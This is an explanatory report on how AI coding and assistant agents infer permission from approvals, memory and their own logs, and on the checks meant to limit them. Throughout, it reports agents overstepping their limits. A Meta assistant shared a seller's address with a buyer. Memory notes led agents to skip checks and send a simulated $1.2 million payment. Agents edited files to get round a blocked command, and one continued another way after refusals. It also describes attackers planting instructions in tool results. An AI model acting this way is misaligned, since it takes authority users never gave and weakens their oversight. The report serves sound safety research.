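The two systems have similar rates of false grants, but Wu and colleagues' predictor has a much higher rate of false refusals, at 14.8% compared with 0.4% for Anthropic's classifier. Most actions in ordinary programming don't resemble anything on the classifier's list of dangers, so it lets them through. The predictor had to decide about personal data, where people with similar histories often disagree. The gap therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's classifier is better at judging what people have permitted.

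### Mistaking an earlier approval for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Better detection of danger would not have prevented these misses.

An instruction or approval can seem to permit an action that the user hasn't agreed to. An instruction such as "Clean up the PR" states a goal but not a method. An approval from earlier in the session may cover the right method but a different target, and Anthropic says of such cases that "one approval isn't a pattern". If the user let the agent delete one old branch (a separate line of work on the code), that decision may have depended on what the branch contained.

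Staff tried to stop the classifier from wrongly concluding that a user had given permission by rewording its instructions, but every fix they found did more harm than good. A stricter reading of consent would also block actions that the user did mean to allow, since people rarely spell out each step. These false grants rose in the second stage, where the model writes out its reasoning and is no longer instructed to block if in doubt. Written reasoning may have caused the increase by letting the model build a case that the user had agreed, but the missing instruction alone could also explain it.

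Muse, Meta's AI assistant, may have made a similar mistake outside programming in September 2026, when it gave a man's home address to a stranger. *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the man was selling a keyboard, entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies. Muse negotiated with a buyer, shared the address and arranged a visit. The seller says it neither asked him nor told him. When the buyer arrived, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from the seller's account, according to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026).

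A seller who enters a pickup address presumably expects some buyer to receive it, so Muse had some reason to share it. But he had not agreed to this buyer or to a visit that night. By his account, Muse treated permission to answer messages as permission to make an appointment at his home. Meta said it was looking into the report, and how Muse reached its decision is not publicly known.

### Why the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations

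The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about them. Otherwise the agent's explanations could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. An agent that overreaches is usually trying to help, so its explanation is likely to be sincere and persuasive.

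If such a classifier judged the meeting-notes assistant's third email, its input would show that the user had agreed to one email to a colleague and that the assistant was now trying to send a spreadsheet to someone else. The input would leave out the assistant's argument that the client already receives the notes.

Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of a web page, mainly because an attacker could plant instructions there. When its staff restored both the explanations and the results, the classifier did worse on the cases of overreach. A version without the explanations, the results or the user's messages made the fewest false grants of any version, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested.

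Without the results, the classifier can't check where the agent got some of its details. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

Delegation can also make an agent's own choice look like the user's. When an agent passes part of its task to a second agent, the instructions appear where a user's message normally would, so everything in them seems authorized. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still visible.

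The company later gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The agent can't slant these facts because they come from checks of the system. Anthropic reports that in tests with the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, far more than human reviewers did. Neither test measures how well it handles a plausible extension of something the user approved.

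### Requests that leave the limits unstated

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that are harder to interpret. They wrote 128 requests for jobs such as deleting old files or restarting a service. The goal was always clear, but the request could leave open which items the agent should touch or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had permitted.

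Part of the reason was that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the actions it did judge, the classifier had a false-grant rate of 70.3% and a false-refusal rate of 31.9%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of task and don't consider the two results contradictory.

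Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents' permission checkers allowed 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded what the user had permitted. Codex's checker blocked 7% of these excessive actions and 10% of the legitimate ones, so its refusals did not help identify which actions were excessive. Decisions also varied when the same actions were checked again. Claude Code's checker originally allowed 13 of 24 excessive actions, then allowed 10 of them in one repeat round and 16 in another.

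Most of these errors arose from unstated rules. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. A checker that knew a file belonged to a colleague still wouldn't know that colleagues' files were off limits.

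Stronger models also misjudged what users had permitted. With a more capable checker, Codex allowed 82 of 84 excessive actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code allowed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's false grants fell from 10 to one, apparently because the stronger model gave no verdict whenever an action reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a refusal.

The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits of each request, for example that the agent could delete only Alex's files from one component in the development environment. They had the checkers judge the same actions again.

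| Agent | False grants, original request | False grants, limits stated | False refusals, original request | False refusals, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the answer key, so the results show what a checker can do when the user states exactly the right limits. Few users would manage that every time, but the experiment suggests that much of what looks like poor judgment comes from missing information, which a better model can't supply. A person reading the same requests would also have had to guess or ask. The checkers could have blocked more of these actions and let the agent ask the user, but they often allowed them without knowing the limits.

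The experiment also helps explain why the results of earlier actions are of limited use to a classifier. Knowing who owns a file, for example, is useful when the classifier also knows whether ownership matters. In a test given to nine models, the rate of false grants was about the same whether the original requests came with the results of earlier actions (62%) or without them (58%). When the requests stated their limits, adding those results reduced the rate from 9% to 2%.

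### Preferences, instructions and precedent

Wu and colleagues' predictor infers what a user usually does with a kind of data, while auto mode's classifier infers what the user meant a particular instruction to cover. A user who usually shares meeting notes may not want to share this week's because they mention a colleague's illness. The predictor might miss that exception even with a long history. The classifier could catch it if the user had mentioned it in the session, but would otherwise have no basis for detecting it.

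Earlier decisions influence the predictor more than auto mode because they are its main evidence. The predictor may apply a single careless "always" to many later requests, including some in other areas of life, so it can go wrong even when it works exactly as designed. Auto mode assumes by default that the agent's own choices are unauthorized, and an earlier approval is only one of the things that can override that default. It makes mistakes when it gives that approval too much weight.

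Every precedent in Wu and colleagues' study was a person's own answer, so the baseline would shift only if a product added the model's predictions to the user's history. The classifier's record already mixes the user's messages with the agent's earlier actions, including those the classifier allowed. If the assistant sent all three meeting emails in one session, the predictor would still have only the user's answer about the colleague, while the classifier's record would also include the assistant's earlier email to the client.

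## Do repeated approvals show what a person wants?

Users often approve actions without looking at them, but a system that learns from approvals assumes that they considered each action and wanted it. In an experiment by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, testers approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands, so their approvals were weak evidence of what they wanted. This inattention makes approvals a poor standard for a model to learn from, but it is also a good reason to let a model check actions in place of a tired person.

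### Prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents to them. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The rates may also differ because most prompts are for routine commands that deserve approval, while a plan contains many choices and a user may reject it just to change one of them.

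The 97% approval rate doesn't show how many unwanted actions users approve. The rate would be 97% if the agent never proposed anything unwanted and users refused 3% of its actions by mistake or because they had changed their minds. It would also be 97% if about 16% of the proposed actions were unwanted, and users approved 99% of the wanted actions and 86.4% of the unwanted ones.

Prompts are also harder to judge than plans, because they show a command instead of what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, so a user may not know what they are agreeing to even after reading the prompt carefully.

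### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

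The testers had no code of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier banking study in which two thirds of the people playing a role ignored every sign of danger, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful than usual.

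Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. The company also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automatic check by default. These are the main reasons for caution, since the sample is large enough that chance would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points.

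### Habituation to warnings

The result fits a long line of research on habituation, in which people respond less to something they have seen many times. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after only the second exposure.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested whether people notice when a familiar message changes. They showed participants the same dialog box many times, then put essential information in a field that had been useless until then. Some versions of the dialog made people wait, or do something that drew their attention to the field, before they could continue. People who saw these versions were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw an ordinary dialog.

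Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 students for three weeks as they installed apps on their own phones. The researchers told the students not to install any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. At first the students rejected 87% of these apps. By the end they rejected 64%, or 55% if the warning always looked the same. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, far fewer than many users of coding agents see.

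After the three weeks, the students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the harmless ones. The researchers asked only once, so the students may have been even more concerned at the start. But a system that learned from their approvals would have inferred that they were becoming relaxed about their photos and credit cards, when they still said they were very worried.

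Habits can also carry over to prompts a person has never seen. For *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people sort pictures of Batman. About a quarter of those who saw a browser's permission request after the first picture accepted it, compared with about 46% of those who had first dismissed 14 routine messages that looked similar. The routine messages did not make people more likely to accept requests that looked different. People also responded to a picture of a yellow duck about as quickly at the end as at the start, so tiredness doesn't seem to explain the result. A system therefore can't avoid the problem by learning only from a user's first approval of each kind of action, because even that approval may come from habit.

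### What users say about their approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking similar. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

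The researchers conclude that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that a system shouldn't treat them alone as a sign that the user wants the same decision in future. They didn't test a system that learns from approvals, and their volunteers may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most users. The volunteers' answers also suggest that some approvals are better evidence of what a person wants than others. About three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests.

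Being careful in general doesn't seem to ensure that people closely review what they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This may be partly because heavy users hear about more incidents, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

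### Fatigue or justified trust

Someone who stops reading prompts may have good reason to. If an agent has run the tests correctly 200 times, the user gains little by studying its 201st request. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% of respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish trust from habituation in 11,429 reviews that 400 people gave to code written by agents. Each reviewer's later reviews were more favorable than their earlier ones, and the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers left an average of 1.01 comments per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

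The researchers think habituation explains this better than trust, because a reviewer who had merely come to trust the agent would approve more while inspecting just as closely. But comments are an imperfect measure of inspection. Reviewers often comment to point out a problem, so they would also comment less if the agents' code had improved, and the researchers did not measure its quality directly. Reviewing finished code also differs from answering a permission prompt.

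Both explanations, though, lead to a similar problem for a system that learns from approvals. A user who approves an action because they trust the agent to choose well hasn't judged that particular action either. If the agent then treats the approval as the user's judgment, it is relying on a judgment that the user left to the agent.

### How much one approval is worth

The method for weighing a user's silence also works for approvals. After a user approves an action, the odds that they wanted it equal the odds before the approval, times the chance that they would approve an action they wanted, divided by the chance that they would approve one they didn't want.

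In the tester experiment, people approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. The experiment did not measure how often people approve actions they want, so this calculation assumes 99%. One approval then multiplies the odds that the user wanted the action by 0.99 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.15, which raises a 50% chance to 53%. If each approval were independent of the others, ten would multiply the odds by about 3.9 and raise the chance from 50% to 80%.

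| Source of the approval rates | Unwanted actions approved | One approval multiplies the odds by | Independent approvals needed to go from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, early in a session | 83% | 1.19 | 27 |
| Testers, all sessions | 86.4% | 1.15 | 34 |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 1.04 | 112 |
| Non-developers in a simulated day | 40.3% | 2.3 | 6 |

One person's approvals are no more independent than their silences, so repeated approvals are weaker evidence than they would be if each were independent. Suppose that 13.6% of people read every prompt and catch every dangerous command, while everyone else approves everything. Ten approvals from the same person could then multiply the odds by at most 1.16, because they would mostly show that this person doesn't read prompts. Real users probably fall between this case and full independence, since most read some prompts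 and not others.

The last row of the table comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant for a day. Those who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the actions their task required and 40.3% of those that went beyond it. Approvals may have been more informative here because there were only 18 prompts and each described the action in plain language. People may also have wanted some of the actions that went beyond the task. Of 34 people, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let the assistant announce their trip publicly.

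Yan also asked participants beforehand what the assistant should never do on its own initiative. Participants in a group that set standing rules were later prompted about 56 actions they had ruled out, and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or clicked without thinking. In both cases, a system that treated the approval as the user's latest preference would replace the earlier "never".

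### What poor review says about automation

People's poor record is also the best argument for taking these decisions away from them. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers rejected only six that it would have allowed, so adding their decisions to the check would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. Someone who insists on approving every command personally may end up less safe as well as slower.

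Data from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users had to opt in to the automatic check at the time, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that the check is better than constant prompts, but noted that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

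The check is designed to catch clearly dangerous actions, such as the planted commands. It does much worse when an action is harmless in itself but goes beyond limits the user never stated. Even so, the case for having a model judge routine actions is strong.

A model that learned to predict the testers' decisions perfectly would approve 86.4% of the dangerous commands, just as they did. Claude Code's check did better because it uses written rules and the user's own messages as its standard instead. Its success is evidence for automating the judgment, but not for learning what is acceptable from people's past approvals.

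Under the same assumptions, a refusal is much stronger evidence of what a user wants than an approval. A refusal divides the odds that the user wanted an action by about 14, so it takes about 19 approvals to cancel one refusal. If people refuse 3% of the actions they want instead of 1%, a refusal divides the odds by only 4.5, which is still a much larger change than an approval makes.

Automation could also make the remaining approvals more informative, because a user who gets two prompts a day is more likely to read them than one who gets 200. In the three-week study of phone apps, students' odds of rejecting a risky permission were about 2.2 times as high after at least a day without warnings.

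Even a careful refusal can be unclear. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The user had meant to rule out the whole approach, but the agent seemed to treat each refusal as applying only to that request.

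## Does an agent's inferred authority grow over time?

An agent that treats its own unchallenged actions as precedents can end up doing things far from anything a person approved, even if every step is small. Researchers have observed parts of this process. Coding agents need fewer approvals as their stored rules accumulate. Agents with memory record permissions more broadly than users granted them, and some record their own actions as permissions. But no published study appears to follow an agent that learns permissions from its own record over months, so nobody knows how fast this happens in ordinary use.

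### How far small steps can reach

A simple model illustrates the mechanism. Suppose an agent can measure how much two actions differ, and takes any action within a distance *d* of a precedent without asking. Under a fixed baseline, the agent never goes further than *d* from an action that a person approved. Under a moving baseline, its first unprompted action can be *d* away from the nearest human approval, its second 2*d*, and its *n*th

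*n* × *d*

The meeting-notes assistant reached the spreadsheet email in two such steps, each adding one new feature.

A developer could make the agent more cautious by halving *d*. This halves the furthest the agent can ever go if the baseline is fixed, but if the baseline moves, the agent can still reach the same place in twice as many steps. That is a short delay if the agent takes hundreds of actions in an afternoon.

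The distance *n* × *d* is a maximum, because it assumes that every step is in the same direction. If each step went in a random direction, the agent's latest action would typically be about √*n* × *d* from the approved one, or 10*d* after 100 steps. But moving back toward the approved action doesn't erase the more distant precedents. If the assistant returns to emailing only colleagues for a month, the spreadsheet email still counts as a precedent the next time the client comes up. The steps are also unlikely to be random, since extra access often helps an agent finish a task and giving up access rarely does.

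### How many steps pass before someone objects

People can interrupt this drift by objecting. If each step has the same chance *q* of drawing an objection, independently of the others, the average number of steps before the first objection is

(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The table applies those rates and an assumed rate of 1% to the model.

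| Chance of an objection at each step | Average number of unopposed steps | Chance that ten steps pass without objection |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 6.4 | 23% |
| 5% | 19 | 60% |
| 1% | 99 | 90% |

The true chance of an objection could well be lower than 5%. The testers saw a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but an agent that infers a permission shows no prompt, and each of its steps looks much like the one before. However, a user sometimes finds out afterward, for instance when the client thanks them for the spreadsheet.

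Whether an agent's authority keeps growing depends on how it responds to objections. If it drops only the latest step and then tries another, an objection rate of 13.6% would leave about 86 of every 100 attempted steps as precedents, and its authority would keep growing. If each objection instead sends it back to the last action a person approved, it would be about six steps beyond that action on average, however long it ran. A user told Salerno and colleagues about a coding agent that seemed to apply each refusal only to the request in question, which is closer to the first case.

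### When a system counts its own decisions

A system can also become more confident without any new evidence. One common way to estimate the chance that a user will approve an action is to start at even odds, as if the user had already approved one such action and refused another. After eight human approvals and no refusals, the estimate is

(8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 9/10

Suppose the system then approves 92 similar actions itself and adds them to the count. The estimate becomes

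(100 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2) = 101/102

The estimated chance that the user would refuse has fallen from 10% to about 1%, although no person has made a decision since the eighth approval.

This can change whether the system asks before acting. If it has to be 99% sure before taking a risky action, it would ask at 9/10 but not at 101/102. It could reach 101/102 by taking 92 minor actions without asking, because those required only 90% confidence, and then apply the same estimate to a risky one. If it counted only the user's decisions, it would still be at 9/10.

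### A lesson from predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a similar loop in software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. Officers discover crime only where they go, so the software's earlier decisions shape the records it learns from.

The researchers represent the records as red and black balls in an urn. Each day, the software draws a ball at random and puts it back. An officer goes to area A if the ball is red and area B if it is black. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same color.

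If both areas have the same crime rate, the software doesn't reliably split visits evenly. When the model starts with one ball of each color, the share of visits to area A settles at a random value, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, all visits eventually go to B. In a simulation with drug-crime data from Oakland, the estimated crime rates would have justified sending officers to the busier of two areas 56.7% of the time, but the share moved toward 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

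Crimes that residents report partly correct the problem, because reports come in from both areas no matter where the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run result when the software combines these reports with officers' discoveries. The table shows the results for crime rates of 10% in area A and 11% in the other area, where area A should receive 47.6% of the visits.

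| Weight given to residents' reports | Long-run share of visits to area A |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% |

For an agent that learns permissions, the user's own decisions would correspond to the residents' reports, and the agent's unchallenged actions to the officers' discoveries. If the comparison holds, a steady supply of human decisions could keep the agent's view of its permissions nearly right, but occasional decisions could not. An agent that asks the user less often as it grows more confident would reduce that supply.

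A more complete remedy in the urn model is to discard records in proportion to how often officers visit each area. If they go to area A 90% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. In simulations, this brought the visits close to the correct shares. It works because officers in area A still observe whether a crime happened. When a system counts its own approval, the record shows only that it approved, so no weighting of that record could reveal what the user wants.

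### How stored approvals accumulate

The best measurement of growth in authority during ordinary use concerns allow rules, which people create. Zhang and colleagues tested the four coding agents that save such rules. For actions that would need approval in a fresh installation, they calculated the share that would run without a prompt after the agent had completed *h* ordinary tasks. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, and the tested actions came from outside each agent's task history.

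Goose reached 100% after one task, since its rule covers every shell command. Gemini CLI, which saves the first word of a command, went from 12% after one task to 44% after two and 84% after 64. After 64 tasks, Codex had reached only 12% and OpenCode 11%. Codex usually saves broader rules than OpenCode, which requires an exact match, so their similar results show that growth also depends on how much an agent's tasks resemble each other.

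These figures measure de facto authority, but they don't show how much of it is excessive. A developer who runs Python all day may be happy to let the agent run it too. The figures also describe only users who grant lasting approvals, since a one-time approval creates no rule. Because every rule comes from a person's decision, the baseline changes only when a person changes it. Gemini CLI's share grew quickly at first and then more slowly, probably because later tasks mostly used programs that already had a rule. If an agent learned from its own actions, its authority wouldn't necessarily grow more slowly over time in this way.

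Many users create lasting rules. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and this share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, for programs such as Python.

The increase can't continue at that rate for a year, because the share would pass 100%. The share also measures how many people have a rule, not how many rules each person has, so it can't show how quickly any one agent's authority grows. Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A rule that someone wrote in a hurry could therefore take effect again months later.

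Experienced users tend to give agents more freedom. According to the news site The Decoder, new Claude Code users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions. People who use an agent that much may have been more trusting from the start. Either way, users chose to expand the agent's authority rather than the agent inferring it.

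### From a chore to a payment

Memory lets an agent extend a permission without anyone writing a rule. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out minor coding chores such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then wrote a note for future sessions. One note by Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

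The researchers had a model compare 599 such notes with what the user had said, using a five-level scale. It judged that 93% of the notes were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. They then gave the notes to agents in new sessions with higher-stakes tasks, which had a median of 9 on a ten-point scale of how much was at stake, compared with 2 for the chores. In one example, an agent sent a simulated $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

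Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of cases. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding chores, but they had about as much effect on tasks from everyday life. The notes also led agents to skip checks they could have run without bothering the user.

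The wording of the notes was only part of the problem, because agents that received the full transcript of the original chore, with the user's exact words and their context, still acted without the check in 10% to 60% of cases. Notes that looked broader also weren't reliably more harmful, so an administrator who read the notes could miss the dangerous ones.

This experiment measures one step, and the researchers designed the tasks to bring out unsafe behavior. But it suggests that an agent's inferred authority may not always grow gradually. In the simple model, a cautious agent takes small steps, whereas these agents went from clearing out files to moving large sums after a single remark.

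### Feeding an agent its own log

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) provides the closest test of self-confirmation. It uses invented cases in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance in which permissions change over time. One model reads the messages and maintains a memory of who may do what. A second model uses only that memory to decide whether to carry out each request. A hidden record of the true permissions shows which decisions are right.

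In the main experiments, the second model's decisions were not recorded in the history. In the self-confirmation test, a line added to the history after each request stated what the second model had done, and the first model updated the memory from it. The test ran for three rounds. A control group received the same number of updates, with neutral notices in place of the log lines.

The models created 171 permissions based only on the agent's own log lines, compared with four in the control group. They did this even when the agent had behaved correctly. In one case, the agent declined to place an unauthorized $5,700 order for a coffee service and escalated the request. The log recorded this, and an active permission for that exact buyer, vendor and amount was then added to the memory.

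The effect on behavior was smaller. After three rounds, the rate of unauthorized actions was 2.7 percentage points higher than in the control group. Almost all of the difference came from purchasing, where the rate rose from 26.4% to 28.8% with the log lines and fell to 21.2% without them. The gap appeared only in the third round, so three rounds may be too few to show how large it would eventually become.

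The agents also lost permissions they should have had. Legitimate actions were 14.3 points lower than in the control group, with the largest loss in cybersecurity, where the memory kept fewer genuine permissions. Cerruti and colleagues haven't traced which log lines caused this. Learning from their own records therefore made the agents less accurate about both what they were allowed to do and what they weren't, and over three rounds it blocked more proper work than it added improper work.

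False permissions can still accumulate because they tend to persist. In a separate experiment on the purchasing cases, the model updated a memory piece by piece. When the memory contained an error, it was still wrong after the next update 97% to 98% of the time. When the memory wrongly permitted an action, the second model carried out that action in 99% of trials, compared with one of 390 trials when the memory was corrected.

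### What a growing memory does

The log lines in that experiment were about permissions, but memory full of unrelated material may also make an agent less careful. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave AI office assistants up to about 4,000 routine messages from an imaginary medical practice or university registrar. After every 200 messages, they tested the assistants on the same 40 requests without saving the answers. They counted a violation, such as disclosing private information or making an unauthorized commitment, only if the same assistant had responded safely without memory.

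Violation rates generally rose as the memory grew. They reached roughly 30% to 50% in systems that search their whole history for relevant material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% in one that uses only recent messages. The researchers had chosen requests that tended to cause trouble. On a random set, the rates were lower but the trend was the same. Shuffling the messages didn't remove the trend, so it came mainly from how much the memory contained and less from each step depending on the one before, which is what the simple model assumes.

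A second experiment more closely resembles an agent following precedent. Agents that work on a developer's computer had a note in memory describing how to carry out a task, like the notes they write themselves. Following the note could expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers kept the note the same and surrounded it with increasing amounts of harmless developer conversation. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed credentials more often as the memory grew, and none ever flagged the problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions lose influence in a long memory, and that frequent routine mentions of credentials make using them seem normal. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

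### Where new precedents come from

A baseline inferred from past behavior keeps moving only if some actions go slightly too far. The Authorization Drift Benchmark, a stress test by Cao and colleagues, shows that capable models can take such actions without an attacker. Six models overreached in 43% to 61% of runs, while seven less capable ones did so in 3% to 39%, partly because they completed fewer tasks of any kind.

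The same overreach also tends to recur. The researchers ran each task four times. On tasks where a model overreached at least once, the three models that overreached most did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. If a similar task came up every week, the overreach would appear in the log most weeks and look like an established routine.

Agents most often overreached by collecting more data than the task required, usually in the first half of a run. Later on, they tended to expand the task itself. Looking up an extra customer file does little visible damage, so a user is less likely to notice or challenge it than an unexpected email.

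Most of this overreach was avoidable, as the clean runs on 86% of the tasks show. However, when a person checked 20 of the tasks, only 70% had a workable route within the limits. Nothing carried over from one task to the next, so the benchmark shows where new precedents could come from, but not whether an agent would learn from them.

### The missing long-term study

No published study appears to have followed an agent over months as it learns permissions from its own record. The studies of allow rules count approvals that people gave. The memory experiments use invented cases and last only a few sessions or rounds. *CreepScope* (2026) measures leftover access only within a single task. Companies whose agents keep logs and memory may have the data for a longer study.

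Such a study would need more than a chart of unauthorized actions over time. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, violations added up over 20 months whether or not the assistant had a memory. The emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. To separate the agent's learning from changes in its work, researchers could run two copies on the same tasks, one with a moving baseline and one with a fixed one, and give both the same test requests every month.

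An agent that asks for permission half as often after six months may have gained authority nobody gave it, or may have learned what its user wants. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask users which of the actions the agent took without asking they would have refused.

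## How much does it help to limit the scope and lifetime of an approval?

Limiting what an approval covers (its scope) and how long it lasts (its lifetime) keeps old approvals from building up into authority that nobody meant to give. In tests, systems with such limits reliably blocked the use of leftover permissions, but they also left more tasks unfinished or sent the user more questions.

### Two separate limits

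Limiting an approval's scope doesn't limit its lifetime, or vice versa. Suppose the user lets the meeting-notes assistant email the colleague. An approval that covers only her address but never expires would still work after she left to join a competitor. If the user instead approved any email for the next ten minutes, the assistant could send the client the spreadsheet right away.

*CreepScope* offers a way to measure the two problems separately. At each step of a task, it counts the permissions that the agent could use but doesn't need for that step, then adds up the counts. If *A*ₜ is the set of permissions the agent can use at step *t*, and *P*ₜ is the set that step requires, the exposure is

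the sum over all steps of |*A*ₜ \ *P*ₜ|

where the bars count the permissions that are in *A*ₜ but not in *P*ₜ. In the paper's example, an agent reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message, and each step needs one permission.

| When the agent gets and loses permissions | Read | Configure | Message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets all three at the start and keeps them | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
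| Gets each one when needed and keeps it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gets each one when needed and loses it after the step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can finish the task in all three cases. In the first row, half of the exposure comes from permissions the agent received too early and half from permissions it kept after their last use. Granting permissions only when the agent needs them removes the first half but not the second, which is the privilege creep.

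Exposure also grows quickly with the length of a task. If each of *n* steps needs a different permission, total exposure is *n*(*n* − 1) when the agent gets every permission at the start, and half that when it collects them along the way. For a 20-step task, the totals would be 380 and 190.

The researchers replayed 12 workflows of four to seven steps, such as storage and cloud administration jobs. Exposure averaged 26 when the agent got everything the task required at the start, 13 when it got permissions as needed and kept them, and 0 when each permission ended with its step. An agent with every permission in its area of work scored about 117. Limiting it to what the task required removed most of that exposure, but permissions kept after their last use still contributed 13 in every case where the agent kept its permissions.

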